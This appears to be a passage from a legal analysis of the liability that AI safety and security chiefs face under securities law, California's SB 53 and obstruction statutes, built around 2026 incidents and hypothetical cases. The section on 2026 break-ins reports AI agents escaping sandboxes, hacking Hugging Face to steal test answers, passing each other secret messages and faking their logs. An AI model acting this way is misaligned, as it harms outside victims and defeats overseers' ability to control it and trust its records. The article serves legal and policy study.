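People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has almost no defense. Directors and the officers who signed can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly and reasonably believed the statement was true. A security or safety chief who is neither a director nor a signer isn't liable under this rule.

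The sums are far larger than California's fines. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 in its base offering, according to the Associated Press. If the price fell to $60 because a falsehood in the registration statement was revealed, buyers could lose up to about $22.5 billion. Directors and signers therefore have a strong reason to question both chiefs closely.

The chief executive and finance chief must certify that, as far as they know, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the procedures that bring important information to them. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Many companies therefore ask other executives to sign internal confirmations of the facts they supplied. The law doesn't require these confirmations, but a safety chief who signs one should treat it like New York's compliance certificate and list any exceptions.

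Security and safety chiefs face their greatest legal exposure from safety frameworks and risk reports, because they usually know more than the signers about whether the content is true. Judge Engelmayer's reasoning about the security page on SolarWinds' website could also apply to a safety report on Anthropic's. A court might also attribute a safety chief's knowledge to Anthropic, as Engelmayer attributed Brown's to SolarWinds.

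SB 53 requires large AI developers to describe their thresholds, safeguards and use of outside testers, which makes it harder for them to limit their legal risk by publishing only vague praise of their own safety. A developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A safety chief can therefore lawfully withhold the instructions for a dangerous experiment, but can't use a redaction to hide that nobody ran it.

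### The 2026 break-ins by models under test

In the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into real outside systems during tests. The best-documented case is OpenAI's. The company was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Staff had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and put the models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access.

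The models, running as many separate agents, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to the California broadcaster KQED. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, describing "tens of thousands of automated actions," as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21.

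An investigation by the AI research centers METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May but limited the investigators to 18 days in June and July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Their report therefore contains little about what OpenAI's executives knew, which is what a court would most want to learn.

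Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. The assessment did not cover a separate incident reported by British government testers.

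Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to CNN. In September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and Google confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems. Nobody at any of the four companies appears to have been charged over these incidents.

OpenAI may not have had to report its incident to California. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody was injured, so the only reporting category that could apply was for a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of increased risk would be the hardest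 to meet. They also noted in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The later finding that agents faked their logs makes deception much easier to show, but it doesn't establish how much the incident increased catastrophic risk.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Hiding an incident from an inquiry can be much more serious than failing to volunteer it before the inquiry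 began.

### A hypothetical theft of model weights during an inquiry

Suppose the FTC is investigating an AI company's security and has demanded details of any unauthorized access to its models. An intruder then copies the weights of an unreleased model. The security chief tells the chief executive and four engineers, but not the lawyers answering the FTC. Three weeks later, those lawyers tell the agency that no outsider has ever obtained the company's weights.

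The company might not otherwise have had to tell anyone in the United States about the theft. The intruder took no personal data, so the state breach notification laws don't apply. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53's reporting duty doesn't apply either. If the company is publicly traded and the theft is material, the SEC's four-day rule applies. If it signed the European code, it should report the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days. But failing to meet either duty wouldn't make the security chief guilty of obstruction.

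The missing fact is whether the chief knew that the FTC had asked about unauthorized access to the models and hid the theft from the lawyers so that the agency wouldn't learn of it. If so, the case closely resembles Sullivan's, and the chief executive's approval would no more excuse the chief than Kalanick's excused Sullivan. But if the chief thought the inquiry concerned only customers' conversations, and told few people about the theft to avoid alerting the intruder, prosecutors would struggle to prove a corrupt purpose.

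An e-mail from the company's lawyers could settle whether the chief knew about the FTC's demand. If the lawyers had sent the chief the demand in January and asked for a list of incidents, the chief could hardly claim ignorance. If they had only asked for the company's privacy policy, the failure would look more like poor communication.

The chief might also be guilty of misprision if they actively concealed the theft, for example by labeling it a "planned transfer test" in the incident log. A prompt report to the FBI would be a strong defense to misprision, but it might not defeat an obstruction charge if the chief still meant to hide the theft from the FTC. A chief who has told the FBI should therefore ask the general counsel how to answer the FTC without damaging the criminal investigation.

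The result also depends on which regulator is investigating. The obstruction statute used against Sullivan covers proceedings before federal agencies, so hiding the theft only from Bonta's investigators would not violate it. Prosecutors would have to use California's laws on false statements and evidence instead.

### A hypothetical framework that promises tests nobody runs

Suppose a publicly traded AI company commits in its framework to having outside biologists test every new model before employees use it. Staff skip these tests for two models because the schedule is too tight. The safety chief then approves two reports stating that the company followed its framework.

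The company could owe California up to $4 million for two failures to follow its framework and two false statements about compliance. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for false statements but not for failing to follow a framework, so the company could still owe up to $2 million even if everyone honestly believed the tests had taken place.

**To assess the safety chief's exposure, we need to find out whether the chief knew, when approving the reports, that the biologists had not tested the models.** If the chief had received an e-mail canceling the tests, the case would resemble the fraud the SEC alleged against Brown. If a deputy had said the tests were complete and supplied convincing results, the chief probably acted in good faith. A chief who approved the reports without looking at any results, despite warnings that the schedule was slipping, might have been reckless, which is also enough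 for securities fraud.

The SEC would also have to show that the falsehood mattered to investors. A court might well find that skipping a test for biological weapons was material, because it could expose the company to huge losses or delay a major product. Missing a deadline to correct a typo in the framework would not be material.

Real frameworks are seldom this clear. In February 2026 critics alleged that OpenAI had released a model without following its own framework. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who objected that OpenAI seemed to be saying "the criteria was ambiguous." The allegation is unproven. Ambiguity can be a good defense if staff applied a reasonable reading before the release, but it is less believable if nobody mentioned that reading until outsiders complained.

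A company that can't keep a promise in its framework can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the promise was to run tests, it is safest to publish the change before stopping them. A safety chief who disagrees with the change can record the objection, and should refuse to approve any report that describes the old tests as ongoing.

### A hypothetical break-in by a model and a late report

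In the last case, a company tests a model's hacking ability over a weekend. The model escapes its sandbox, enters the network of a firm that makes hospital software and copies some files. An analyst notices on Saturday and tells the safety chief on Monday. The company warns the software firm 12 days later.

A person who deliberately did what the model did would probably have committed a federal crime, but prosecutors can't charge a model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access without authorization, and the staff intended the model to hack only inside the sandbox. If none of them meant it to enter the hospital software firm's network, prosecutors would have trouble finding anyone who committed the felony. Without a felony, the safety chief couldn't be guilty of misprision for keeping quiet about the intrusion.

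**An important unknown is whether anyone let the model continue after learning that the target was real.** Suppose the analyst realized on Saturday that the network belonged to a real company but let the model run until Sunday to see how far it would get. Prosecutors could argue that from then on the analyst was intentionally using the model to enter the network. If the safety chief learned this on Monday and had the logs changed so that the model appeared to have stopped on Saturday, the chief might have concealed a felony. No court appears to have decided how the hacking law applies to such a case.

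If the analyst stopped the model at once, the delay is more likely to be the company's problem than the chief's. SB 53 would give the company 15 days from discovery to report the incident, if it qualified at all. New York's 72-hour deadline will be harder to meet once it applies, although the period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Under the European code, a company should report a serious cyberattack within five days.

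The SEC's four-day disclosure rule covers incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them. It might apply to the AI company if the escaping model also damaged the company's network, but not just because the model attacked someone else. If the software firm is publicly traded, it may have to make its own disclosure, and each day the AI company stayed silent would make it harder to find out what happened. The software firm could also sue the AI company for negligence.

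The chief could still be liable to the AI company for breaching an officer's duty of oversight, but only for acting in bad faith. Taking 12 days to check whose network the model had entered would be slow but probably not bad faith, whereas keeping a confirmed break-in from the chief executive until after a share sale might be. The 2026 incidents also make it harder to claim that such an escape was unimaginable. A safety chief who now approves a hacking test should have a written rule for stopping it, the name of someone on duty all weekend, and a way to reach the victim within hours.

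### Why an honest misjudgment is different

All three cases depend on what somebody knew. The analogy with Sullivan and Brown fails when a safety chief honestly but wrongly believes that a model is safe. The cases against the two men concerned existing facts, whereas a safety chief usually has to predict how a new kind of system will behave in situations nobody has tested.

No prosecutor or regulator appears to have brought a case against an AI company's safety chief, so there is no precedent for how a court would judge such a prediction. The nearest guidance comes from cases about opinions, such as *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), which concerned opinions in a registration statement for a share sale. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the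 company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion.

"Outside experts tested this model for two weeks" is a statement of fact that someone can check, whereas "We believe that this model poses a low risk of catastrophe" is an opinion. A careless factual error can also create some legal risk, because the SEC needs to prove only negligence for some claims about the sale of securities. The miscounted survey response that METR found in Anthropic's February 2026 report is far from fraud, but a safety chief who learns of such a mistake should correct the report promptly, because leaving it in place would no longer be an honest mistake.

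Misjudging a model's danger also differs from the failures for which regulators have punished executives without alleging deceit. Carlos Abarca of TSB had a personal duty under British banking rules, and the regulator could point to checks he hadn't made. None of the AI laws described here gives a safety chief a similar personal duty. Any fine the European Commission imposes for negligence also falls on the company.

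The harder case is a chief who sincerely thinks the risk is low but hides the reasons for doubt. Suppose three of five testers think a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the chief agrees with the other two. The chief could honestly publish that view as a personal judgment, even if the majority later proved right. But a statement that the testers had found no cause for concern would be false, even if the model never hurt anyone.
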